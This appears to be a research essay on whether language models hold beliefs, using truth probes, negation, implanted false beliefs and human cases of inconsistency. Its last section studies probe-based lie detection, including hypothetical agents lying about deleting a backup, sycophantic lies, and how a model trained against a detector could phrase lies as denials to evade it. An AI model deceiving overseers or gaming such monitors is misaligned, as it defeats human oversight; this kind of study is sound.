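Fodor's account assumes that the system has inner states with meanings. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding set out three conditions for finding such states in language models, focusing on linguistic properties such as whether a word is singular or plural. A pattern of activation represents a property if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern for that information, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

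After the prompt "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If a probe can identify "these" as plural from the model's activations, the activations carry that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can edit the activation for "these" from plural to singular and see whether "apple" becomes more likely. If it does, the model uses the information, and the edited activation misrepresents the word, because the prompt still contains "these".

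Harding's conditions don't include consistency. They matter for truth probes because they rule out states that merely carry information. For example, Othello-GPT's activations might have recorded only the list of moves, with the probe computing the board position from that list. Editing the activations showed that the model used the information about the squares.

There is similar evidence for states that track truth. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) compared whether models retracted their answers with a probe's reading of whether they took those answers to be correct. Models tended to stand by answers with a "correct" reading and retract those with an "incorrect" one, even when the reading was wrong about the answer. Shifting the activations to change the reading also changed whether the models retracted. So the state carried information, influenced behaviour and could be mistaken.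 Schouten and colleagues found a comparable effect on inference. When they changed how a model represented one sentence, the reading for the next sentence changed too.

Retraction is also a way of rejecting a claim without judging a negated sentence. In Fodor's terms, a mind might have a second box, for sentences it rejects. It could then disbelieve "Paris is in Spain" by having that sentence in the second box, with no inner symbol for "not". Such a mind would break the rule that disbelieving a claim means believing its negation, but it would be odd to conclude that it had no beliefs.

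Goldstein and Levinstein survey a wider range of theories and draw five conditions from them:

- The state carries information about the world.
- It helps to cause the system's behaviour.
- It takes part in reasoning of the kind we expect from beliefs and desires.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
- It carries its information as the result of a selection process, such as evolution or training.

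They argue that language models meet all five conditions, but allow that a system can meet them to different degrees and that some robot vacuum cleaners may slightly meet a few. Only the condition about reasoning has much to do with negation, since ordinary reasoning uses the denial of a claim to rule it out. They also cite evidence against their own view. For example, some researchers think that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. They also think belief requires more than representation, because a believer must be disposed to act.

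### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than Harding does, because they are looking for a representation of truth that could serve as a model's beliefs. They propose four standards:

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings for related sentences fit together. This covers negations, combinations with words like "and", and different wordings of the same claim.
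- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, which may seem strange because people have false beliefs. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, and they admit that this may be more appealing philosophically, because someone who controlled all of that data could trick the model into believing almost anything. But it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet, and false beliefs, even reasonable ones, wouldn't explain why the model performs so well.

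Use is the hardest standard to test. A model that acquires more true beliefs should get better at whatever it is trying to do, whether that is informing people or deceiving them. Researchers who don't know its goal can't easily predict how a change in its beliefs should change its answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence. The first comes from theories of rational belief, which assign degrees of belief to single statements and their combinations, and require those degrees to obey the rules of probability. If beliefs are to explain a model's success, they should at least roughly resemble the beliefs that these theories describe. Second, two ways of measuring the same attitude should give the same result. Third, they want to be able to understand a model as seeing the world in roughly one way, and they ask what it would really believe if its readings for the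 claims that seven exceeds two and that two is at most seven were far apart.

Only some of this supports treating coherence as a condition for belief. Theories of rational belief describe how beliefs ought to fit together, but people's beliefs often don't fit together that way. The point about measurement concerns the probe, so it doesn't set a condition for belief. The question of what a capricious model really believes comes closest to supporting such a condition. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest in a note that without some coherence we couldn't make sense of a model as representing truth, and they compare this with the role of coherence in Davidson's and Lewis's theories. This would support requiring only a minimum of coherence, and they say that all four of their standards come in degrees.

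*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* presents the standards as conditions that any representation must meet to be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's own claims are more cautious. They acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations, and that uniformity in particular goes against the spirit of those accounts. They look inside models because behavioural evidence is limited and access to the inner workings is unusually good. They conclude that if no representation met the standards, attributing beliefs to models would be unhelpful, or much less helpful, but they don't conclude that the models would have no beliefs.

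Chalmers has a different reason to care about negation. He wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that would continuously record a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough for this, because "kill" and "humans" are active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

But a log can distinguish p from not-p even if the system is inconsistent. If a system believed both, an accurate log would list both. Chalmers's example shows that a good instrument must be sensitive to negation, but it doesn't settle whether a believer must be consistent.

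Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four standards. They trained linear probes on the activations that pass from layer to layer and on the output of individual attention heads, where the results were particularly encouraging. To measure coherence, they used probes adjusted to give realistic probabilities and also tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on. The large models did well on accuracy and use, and training on varied data produced truth directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

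They conclude that the results support attributing attitudes such as belief to language models on some standard theories, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays. This conclusion makes sense if coherence comes in degrees. It would make much less sense if belief required full coherence, since a moderate score would rule out beliefs however well the models did on the other standards.

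### How deep an implanted belief goes

Researchers can also study the role of a representation by giving a model a new one. *Believe It or Not* implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. It compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents mixed with ordinary web text. It then tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks and defended it under pressure, and whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for things it already knew.

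One of the claims was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F. To test how far the belief spread, the researchers asked the model for outputs such as code to control a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Direct editing did poorly. Prompting and training both led the model to use most of the claims in such tasks, but only the trained models usually maintained them when a second model argued against the claims for four turns.

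*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* reports an attempt to combine the advantages of both methods by training models to accept whatever facts appear in a special part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned those facts when someone kept disputing them. A representation can therefore guide a model in ordinary tasks without being as stable as we expect a firm belief to be.

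For most of the implanted claims, truth probes labelled the new claim true and the fact it replaced false. So the model's representation of the old fact had changed too, as it should if the two can't both be true. This is a kind of consistency, but not consistency under negation, because 350°F and 450°F are incompatible answers rather than a statement and its negation. The probes gave similar results for models that had only received the claim in a prompt, so they couldn't show which models would keep asserting it when challenged.

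In a stricter test, the researchers searched a smaller Llama model for any linear direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They found one for most of the claims, but not for the most plausible ones. They caution that a detectable difference needn't mean the model disbelieves a claim, since the invented documents differed from ordinary text in other ways, such as using more words that express surprise.

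They also gave another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason about claims it had learned in the same way. This had almost no effect on how often it relied on them. Sometimes, though, the model mentioned both baking temperatures, noted that 350°F was common advice, and wrongly settled on 450°F. It still treated the two temperatures as competing answers and chose between them, which tests that use contrast pairs don't allow a model to do.

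### An accurate reading that ignores "not"

The hardest case for a representationalist is a state that seems to do everything a belief should except respond to negation. Suppose a direction in a model's activations gives accurate readings for affirmative sentences about cities, and the model relies on it. It gives a high reading for "Paris is in France", but also for "Paris is not in France". The polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues found behaves like this. The second reading is a mistake if the direction represents that the sentence is true, but not if it represents that Paris is in France.

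Fodor faced a similar choice with someone who mistakes a painted mule for a zebra. He thought their concept still means "zebra", because mules trigger it only because zebras do, while zebras would trigger it even if mules didn't. If the direction represents truth, its high reading for "Paris is not in France" would have to be a mistake that depends in the same way on its response to true sentences. A simpler explanation is that this sentence and "Paris is in France" both get a high reading because the model has connected Paris with France.

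Theories based on selection support the same conclusion. On one such theory, toads' visual states represent small, dark, moving objects because responding to those objects helped toads catch flies. Training similarly keeps whatever helps a model predict text. A record of which city is in which country helps it predict sentences with and without "not", as long as later layers take account of that word.

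The model can therefore believe that Paris is in France whatever the reading is for the negated sentence. Whether it can also judge the negated sentence depends on what the later layers do. Researchers could test this by shifting the reading from high to low while the model answers a question. The table shows what would happen if the later layers took "not" into account and if they ignored it.

| Question | Reading | Takes account of "not" | Ignores "not" |
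|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Paris is in France? | High | Yes | Yes |
| Is it true that Paris is in France? | Shifted to low | No | No |
| Is it true that Paris is not in France? | High | No | Yes |
| Is it true that Paris is not in France? | Shifted to low | Yes | No |

Both models have an accurate representation that guides their answers, and a probe at the layer in question would give identical readings for the two. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, both representations also lack uniformity. They say that a direction isn't uniform if it has to be read in reverse for some topics, because those topics then need a different method of reading. The same reasoning applies to a direction that has to be read in reverse for negated sentences. They add that a more sophisticated method might restore uniformity if researchers knew where and how to look for each belief.

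One such method would be a probe that reversed its reading whenever a sentence contained a negation. It would be accurate and coherent for both models, but in the model that ignores "not", the probe would be handling the negation that the model fails to handle. It would report that the model rejects "Paris is not in France" when the model answers yes to it. Good scores for accuracy and coherence therefore can't replace a test of use.

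The model that ignores "not" has no representation of the negated claim and no way of deriving one, so a representationalist should deny that it has negative beliefs about where cities are. The case for attributing affirmative beliefs to it is stronger. One objection is that human belief involves much more than this model can do. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies that even if Fodor's criteria are incomplete as an account of human belief, they may pick out a simpler kind of representation that is still mental.

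Such a model would make more mistakes with new information than with old. If it read "The bridge is not open" and ignored the negation, it would store the claim that the bridge is open and plan a route across it. A representationalist would say it believed the bridge was open. The belief would be false, but it wouldn't contradict anything else in its belief box.

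## Human and animal believers who fail the test

Interpretationists and representationalists can both accept a believer that mishandles negation. A more direct test of the requirement is to look at people and animals that everyone agrees have beliefs. If any of them violate a version of negation consistency, that version can't be necessary for belief, whatever theory of belief is right.

### Saying no to both, or yes to both

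In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of his American sample whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy and the other half whether it should forbid them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures as 62% and 46%, apparently because it includes people with no opinion.

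Each person answered only one question, so nobody contradicted themselves. But people were assigned to the two halves at random, so both halves should have had much the same opinions. If 62% of the public would refuse to allow the speeches and 46% would forbid them, at least 16% would neither allow nor forbid them. Assuming that forbidding something is the same as not allowing it, those people break the rule that disbelieving a claim means believing its negation. Qwen tends to lean towards "no" on both a question and its negation, which breaks the same rule.

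Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples from several countries and found a significant difference in 35 of them. The effect size was about three times Rugg's (1.96 against 0.65). The difference doesn't appear on every topic, though. In American experiments from 1989, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. For a speech by an admitted communist, the figures were 34% and 35%.

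"Forbid" and "allow" may not be exact opposites. Frankovic suggests that "allow" can imply approval, so someone might want the state neither to approve of a speech nor to stop it. Another possible explanation, cited in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, is that people look for extra arguments before agreeing to a ban in case they have to defend their answer.

In other surveys, some people agree with opposite claims. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser report an example in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of a similar group agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. These shares add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would agree with both claims if asked about each separately.

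Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing "acquiescence", and they usually attribute it to haste, politeness or the lack of a firm opinion. Some respondents may barely read the questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* concludes that inattentive and fraudulent answers produced one of the patterns in an earlier study of acquiescence.

People may believe contradictory conspiracy theories less often than some research suggests. Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012) found in *Dead and alive* that the more people believed Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they believed she had been murdered. But van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues pointed out in *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023) that people who reject both theories produce the same correlation, because they rate both low. In four studies with 7,641 adults, the correlation came mostly from people who believed the official accounts.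 Among those who didn't, the pooled results showed a negative correlation. Some people do believe both theories, but van Prooijen calls them exceptions in *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science.

The surveys therefore give good evidence that people's answers often violate negation consistency, but much weaker evidence that their beliefs do. If someone agrees with both claims about crime, a researcher would conclude at most that the person has no real opinion on who is to blame, not that the person has no beliefs at all. If we treat models the same way, a failed pair can cast doubt on whether a model holds a particular belief, but not on whether it has any beliefs.

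### Believing what you read

In *How Mental Systems Believe* (1991), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept a claim in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a second step. On this view, people briefly accept contradictions all the time. For example, someone who knows that Paris is in France and reads "Paris is not in France" believes both for a moment.

In one of his experiments, people read definitions of unfamiliar words, such as "A monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded and they had to press a button. These interruptions made people more likely to remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false, as if the interruption had prevented the second step.

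Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. The earlier statements, such as "A monishna is a star", told people little when they were false. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that were informative when false, interruptions no longer had the same effect. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013), in *Spinoza's Error*, told participants in advance which sources were reliable. The participants remembered false statements as false about as well as they remembered true ones as true.

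If Gilbert were right that people begin by accepting what they read, they would break a rule against contradictory beliefs whenever they read an obvious falsehood. A rule against only lasting contradictions could still hold. Something similar may happen in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where early layers seem to represent a negated sentence as if it had no "not" and later layers correct this. If people's first reactions don't count against them, it would be unreasonable to count the early layers against the model. Even if Gilbert is wrong, people often find negated sentences harder to understand than affirmative ones, as Goethe University Frankfurt's *Why saying NO is more difficult to understand* reports.

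### Pierre and Priest

Careful thinkers can also accept p and not-p. Saul Kripke described one in *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979). Pierre grows up in France, where he hears about a wonderful city called Londres and comes to believe that "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours, and sincerely says "London is not pretty". He never realises that Londres and London are the same city.

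If we translate his French sentence, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. Yet he has made no mistake in reasoning. Kripke stresses that Pierre could be a leading logician, because logic alone would not reveal that the two names refer to one city. His credences may also be inconsistent. If he is 90% sure of each sentence, a bookmaker could charge him 0.90 each for a bet in French that London is pretty and a bet in English that it isn't. Exactly one of the bets will return 1, so Pierre is certain to lose 0.80.

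One could avoid this conclusion by saying that Pierre thinks of the city in two different ways, so the contents of his beliefs don't contradict each other. The rule against contradictory beliefs then still holds, but only for contents that the believer would recognise as the same. If we instead identify beliefs by the city they are about, Pierre shows that a rational believer can violate both the rule for beliefs and the rule for credences.

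A model might be in Pierre's position if it accepted a claim in French and rejected it in English without connecting the names. But this can't excuse most failures on contrast pairs, because the two sentences usually use the same names in the same language and differ only in the word "not", as in "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain".

Graham Priest knowingly accepts some contradictions. One concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then its claim is correct, so it isn't true. If it isn't true, then its claim is correct, so it is true. In his book *In Contradiction* (1987), Priest concludes that it is both true and not true. Classical logic would then let him infer anything, including that Paris is in Spain, so he uses a logic that doesn't allow this inference.

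Priest thus deliberately violates the rule against contradictory beliefs. He also rejects the rule linking disbelief to negation, because he accepts the negation of the paradoxical sentence without rejecting the sentence itself. If he is confident of both the sentence and its negation, his credences in them add up to more than one. But he thinks true contradictions are rare, and he treats "Paris is in France" and its negation just as everyone else does.

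Quine argued against such views that anyone who accepts a contradiction has changed the meaning of "not". That would be plausible if Priest accepted contradictions about trains and restaurants. But he uses the word normally almost everywhere, so he probably means what we mean by it and has an unusual theory about paradoxes. Even philosophers who find the theory absurd accept that he believes it. His case doesn't help a model that says yes to both sentences about Madrid, because the model has no theory on which both would be true.

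### Believers without a word for "not"

One version of negation consistency requires only that anyone who can have an attitude to p can also have one to not-p. The survey respondents, Pierre and Priest all meet this requirement, because they can think negative thoughts. The best candidates for violating it are animals and very young children.

In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), José Luis Bermúdez argues that a creature without language can't negate a whole thought, because this would require it to think about its own thoughts, but that it can use a simpler form of negation, which he calls proto-negation. An animal may represent a gazelle as present at a watering hole or as absent from it. It treats presence and absence as incompatible, so learning that the gazelle is absent rules out its being present. But the animal has no general symbol for "not" that it could add to any thought.

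In a common experiment, a researcher hides a treat in one of two cups, then shows an animal that one of them is empty. An animal that chooses the other cup may be reasoning by elimination, or it may simply be avoiding the empty cup. Mody and Carey (2016) used four cups to tell these explanations apart. They hid one sticker in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then showed children that one cup in the first pair was empty. The other cup in that pair must then contain a sticker, while each cup in the second pair has an even chance of containing one. A child who merely avoids the empty cup has no reason to prefer any of the remaining three. Three-year-olds chose the cup that had to contain a sticker more often than chance, but children of two and a half didn't. Baboons later passed a similar test, so language may not be necessary for this kind of reasoning.

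Children start saying "no" around their first birthday, mostly to refuse things. They take much longer to understand it as a denial. In *What Do You Mean, No?*, Feiman, Mody and colleagues (2017) hid a toy in one of two places and told children where it wasn't. Only children aged about 27 months or older could use this to find the toy.

An 18-month-old who saw someone put a ball in a bucket will look for it there, and it is natural to say that she believes it is in the bucket. If belief required the ability to think negated thoughts, we would have to be sure she had that ability before saying so. She may well have it before she knows the word "not", and the cups test may be too hard for her. So children don't refute the requirement outright, but they do show that belief doesn't require understanding the word "not", unless they have no beliefs until they understand it at about 27 months.

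In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson concludes that only creatures with language have beliefs. He discusses a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up an oak, although the cat has climbed a maple. He doubts that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, because he sees no way to say what else the dog believes about oaks, or whether it thinks of the oak as a tree at all. But a belief can have vague content. The dog's belief may be about that tall thing over there rather than about an oak, and it would still explain the barking.

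If the dog has a belief, then proto-negation is probably enough for having beliefs. Some models clearly have proto-negation. Othello-GPT, for example, represents a square as white or blank, and either excludes black. A model that ignored "not" but rejected "Paris is in Spain" because it placed Paris in France would be in a similar position. Unlike the dog, though, it would respond to sentences containing "not" as if it understood them, and its answers would often be wrong.

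### Lewis's two maps of Princeton

Some people hold contradictory beliefs for years because they use them in different situations. David Lewis wrote in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he had held three beliefs that could not all be true: that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, fills in how someone with these beliefs might behave. On the train, he points along the tracks when asked which way is north. On Nassau Street, he points across the street. It wouldn't help to say that he has a single inconsistent picture of the town, because he doesn't wander about at random or look puzzled. He behaves like someone with one sensible map in one place and a different sensible map in the other:

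| Where he is | What he relies on |
|---|---|
| On the train | The railway and the street both run north to south |
| On Nassau Street | The railway and the street both run east to west |

Lewis concluded that his beliefs were divided into fragments, each of them consistent, and that different situations called up different fragments. The belief that the street and the railway were parallel belonged to both fragments. When he put the fragments together, he decided that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast to southwest.

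Fragments can be separated by task as well as by place. Robert Stalnaker imagined a shrewd chess player who is bad at explaining chess. In Egan's version, the player plays superbly while giving his friends terrible advice, so one set of beliefs guides his moves while another guides his words. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo therefore describe a believer with an "access table", which lists the information available to the person for each kind of task. The table above is a simple access table.

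If Lewis was right, the rule against contradictory beliefs and the rule for credences hold within a fragment but not across all of a believer's fragments. Egan even thinks fragmentation can be rational. If you know that one way you form beliefs is unreliable, keeping the beliefs it produces separate prevents them from affecting your other beliefs.

The idea could become too easy to apply. Egan passes on a warning from Elga and Rayo that if the situations in the table are too specific, the table becomes a list of what the person does and explains nothing. If every question had its own fragment, no pattern of answers could count against the claim that someone has beliefs.

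### Fragmented, or no settled view?

Suppose a model accepts a claim in one context and its negation in another. It could be fragmented like Lewis, or it could have no settled view and answer according to accidents of wording. Counting its answers won't always tell these apart. Here are two imaginary models that answer 80 questions about whether a museum opens on Mondays:

| Model | Says yes when planning trips | Says yes in quizzes | Says yes overall |
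|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmented | 38 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
| No settled view | 21 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 40 of 80 |

Both models answer yes half the time, but the first model's answers depend on a difference between tasks that we can describe without looking at the answers. To avoid Elga and Rayo's problem, a researcher should choose the contexts in advance and test them on new questions. Rewording a question within a context should rarely change the answer.

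A fragment should also do more than produce one sentence. When the first model plans a trip, it should schedule the museum visit for a Monday, and change the plan if it learns that the museum's hours have changed. Its quiz answers might stay the same. Egan expects this of fragmented believers, since evidence that updated every fragment equally would gradually make the fragments all the same. Finally, a researcher could show the model both of its answers. A fragmented believer that grasped the conflict should try to resolve it, as Lewis did, rather than accept whichever answer it saw last.

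The Llama model trained on false documents about gravity passes part of this test. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but rejected the law when asked to criticise it, and the two tasks are easy to tell apart in advance.

The models that answered "Madrid" when asked for a city that isn't the capital of Spain are a much weaker case for fragmentation. They would need a fragment containing the belief that Madrid isn't the capital, which becomes active only when a question contains "not". Nothing suggests that the models use such a belief for anything else. Whether they repeat an answer also depends partly on which city they usually give, which makes a slip more likely than a second set of beliefs about Spain.

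### Who has the beliefs?

Two answers contradict each other only if the same believer gives both. This is rarely in doubt with a person, although Egan asks how fragmented someone could be before we should speak of several agents sharing a body. With a language model, the believer might be the trained model, a single conversation, or the character the model is playing.

Goldstein and Levinstein raise the possibility of treating each conversation as a separate believer, which would excuse many failures. But thousands of separate conversations name Madrid as the capital of Spain, and the obvious explanation is that they all draw on the same trained model. If we attribute the belief to the model to explain this agreement, we should also attribute to it any stable disagreement between its conversations.

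The characters a model plays make a stronger case for separate believers. A model playing Darwin can assert that light travels through an ether while denying it out of character. This is no more contradictory than an actor's lines. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that ordinary training on a character's answers produced a character that was easily talked out of such views. They had Llama 3.3 70B state something its character would have believed, and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by its statement only 14% of the time when it was a falsehood the character would have believed, compared with 65% when it was a truth from the character's era. It often gave up the falsehood while staying in character.

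A more thorough method trained the model to follow a written account of the character's outlook, and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The model now defended 62% of the falsehoods its character would have believed, but only 13.5% of similar falsehoods the character would have rejected. It also denied modern truths far more often than before. The truth probe's readings for the character's falsehoods rose by 0.12, compared with 0.05 after ordinary training. This was still only about an eighth of the gap between the probe's average readings for false and true sentences.

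Training unrelated to characters had a larger effect on the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models that become broadly harmful after training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. In the Llama version, the probe's readings for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended 56% of the false claims they tested and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time. So there may be no general answer to whether a character has its own beliefs. A lightly trained Darwin looks like a role the model plays, but deeper training changes some of what the model itself treats as true.

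Another problem with treating a single conversation as the believer is that its beliefs may not last until the end. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested 16 models on five things that people rarely doubt, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth isn't flat. Over 20 turns, a user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model couldn't verify its training data, and exploited anything it conceded, but never offered evidence about the claim itself. Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgment, although some models from February 2026 resisted pressure that had worked on those from October 2025.

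The results don't show how often the models gave in. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in at a given turn if it did so in any of the five runs. A model that gave in 10% of the time at that turn would have a 41% chance of being counted (1 − 0.9⁵). They also treated saying "The Earth is flat" and declining to take a position as the same kind of failure, though the second is much milder.

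Giving in doesn't violate negation consistency either. A model that starts by accepting that the Earth is round and ends by accepting that it is flat lacks stability, but it may have been consistent at each point. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these claims didn't work as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They don't infer that models have no core beliefs, or no beliefs at all.

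Sokol and colleagues didn't put people through the same conversations. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, about three quarters of participants agreed at least once with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Many of them said afterwards that they had known the group was wrong. A model may also be going along with the user, and we can't tell from its words alone. In a supplement to an earlier version of their study, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 maintained that the Moon landings happened until they gave it a "friendly" personality. It then said that, if forced to name a number, it would put the chance that they happened at 50%. The new personality may have changed what the model believed, or only how willing it was to disagree.

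### How far the comparison goes

A person who fails a negation test usually gives us many other reasons to think they have beliefs. Lewis found his way around Princeton, and the toddler who doesn't understand "not in the bucket" looks in the bucket, finds it empty and tries somewhere else. People can find out that their beliefs are wrong by acting on them, but a model that only answers questions gets no such correction. This difference matters less for coding agents, which run their programs and see them fail.

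People also tend to make their answers fit together once they see the connection. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said the United States should admit communist reporters, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a communist country should admit American reporters. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect was significant in only about a third of their samples, but it was clear in the combined data. Models can correct themselves too. When Sokol and colleagues questioned Gemini 3 Pro, it answered that evolution was false, then retracted this answer under further pressure and called it a mistake.

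Such a correction may not last, though. Lewis kept his new mental map of Princeton, but a model that corrects a contradiction in one conversation usually starts the next with the same weights. Unless it has lasting memory or its developers retrain it, it can make the same mistake again.

The causes of failure may also differ. Acquiescent people are often tired, polite or indifferent, which doesn't obviously apply to a model that repeats "Paris" because Paris is its usual answer to negated questions. A model can also write a long proof that depends on negation at every step and then get a simple negated question wrong, which would be strange in a person. Human failures therefore can't show that a model with similar scores has beliefs. They still count against requiring perfect consistency for belief, because a requirement has to hold for every believer, whatever causes the failures. Anyone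 who wants a stricter standard for models has to say which missing ability justifies it, such as perception, action or lasting self-correction, and testing for that ability directly would then be simpler.

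## What negation failures mean for lie detection and honesty

A model that mishandles "not" may still have beliefs, but a lie detector that mishandles it will clear some liars and accuse some honest speakers. Suppose a coding agent says "I did not delete the backup", and a researcher checks the statement with a truth probe. Calling it a lie takes several steps:

1. The model says that it did not delete the backup.
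2. The probe gives this statement a low reading.
3. So the model represents the statement as false.
4. So the model believes that it deleted the backup.
5. So the model is lying.

A negation failure in the probe breaks the step from the reading to the representation (2 to 3). If the probe follows the polarity-sensitive direction, "I did not delete the backup" gets the reading that "I deleted the backup" should get. The detector then classifies honest denials as lies and false denials as honest. This is serious because people would often use a lie detector on denials, since an agent hiding that it broke a rule will probably deny breaking it.

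The later steps can fail even if the probe handles "not" perfectly. The model may not use the representation as a belief, and someone who says something they believe is false may be acting or joking.

### A detector that gets denials wrong

Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of affirmative statements and 5% of negated ones, and one statement in five is negated. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%, which sounds mediocre but usable. The table shows its verdicts on 1,000 statements, assuming that a tenth of the affirmative statements and a tenth of the negated ones are lies, and that within each group the detector is equally accurate on lies and honest statements.

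| Statements | Lies caught | Lies missed | Honest, flagged | Honest, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 affirmative | 76 | 4 | 36 | 684 |
| 200 negated | 1 | 19 | 171 | 9 |

The detector flags 172 negated statements, and only one of them is a lie. Of the affirmative statements it flags, 68% are lies, but the share falls to 27% when the negated statements are included.

Random errors would do less damage because a researcher could average them out. If a detector with 77% accuracy made independent errors, taking the majority verdict on three rewordings of each statement would raise its accuracy to about 87%. With the detector in the table, the same procedure would raise accuracy on affirmative statements to 99% but lower it below 1% on negated ones, as long as the rewordings kept the negation. Systematic errors are also easier to exploit. If training rewarded a model for escaping this detector,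 the model could learn to phrase its lies as denials without getting better at hiding what it represents.

On the other hand, a systematic error is easy to correct once someone has found it. Reversing the verdicts on negated statements would make this detector 95% accurate on both kinds. But it is hard to know which verdicts to reverse. "I left the backup alone" denies the deletion without a negating word, and it isn't obvious whether the model encodes it as a negation.

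### Lies in conversation

Bürger and colleagues addressed the problem by training the probe on both affirmative and negated statements and separating the general truth direction from the polarity-sensitive one. They then tested whether a detector trained on these simple sentences could catch lies in conversation. For *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) had written 52 role-play scenarios in which lying could help a model reach a goal, such as making a sale. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's responses, Bürger and colleagues' method was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression, a standard linear probe, and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The scenarios didn't test negation in particular, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from handling "not".

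In all of these conversations, the truth or lie came at the end. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested what happens when it comes earlier. They turned 5,202 true and false statements, some negated, into short conversations with an assistant, and made longer versions by adding unrelated small talk after the statement. On the same LLaMA model and a similar Mistral model, probes trained on the bare statements worked well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones, where Bürger and colleagues' method also did poorly.

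Ending each conversation with a request to consider whether it contained lies improved the results greatly. A request to count its letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from giving all the conversations the same ending. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens wrote the assistant's replies themselves and use "lie" for any falsehood, so their experiment tests only how a model represents what it reads. Even in this setting, a detector that had learned to handle negation could still miss a falsehood because small talk followed it.

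### Different kinds of lie

The kind of lie also matters. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within works of fiction, and ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But on two other sets of lies, these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55.

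One set contained sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie. In the other set, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against expectations and counted as lies. A probe that tracked only literal truth would have ranked those statements in reverse, with an AUROC near 0. A score near 0.5 suggests that the prompt also changed how the model represented the statements.

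Training a single probe on all the kinds of truth restored good performance on each. The failure therefore resembles the one with negation, where a general direction exists but a probe trained on too narrow a set of sentences doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work on one kind of truth to those that work on all.

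However, the model may not rely on the general direction. In an experiment on a smaller Llama model, shifting activations along directions specific to one kind of truth slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer to a factual question over a wrong one (by 0.05 on average, in log probability), while shifting them along the general direction weakened it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can read but which plays no part of its own in producing answers. Another possible explanation is that the direction also reflects sycophancy, which has little to do with factual questions. If the model doesn't use the direction, an accurate reading of it is poor evidence of what the model believes, since use is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for a belief-like representation.

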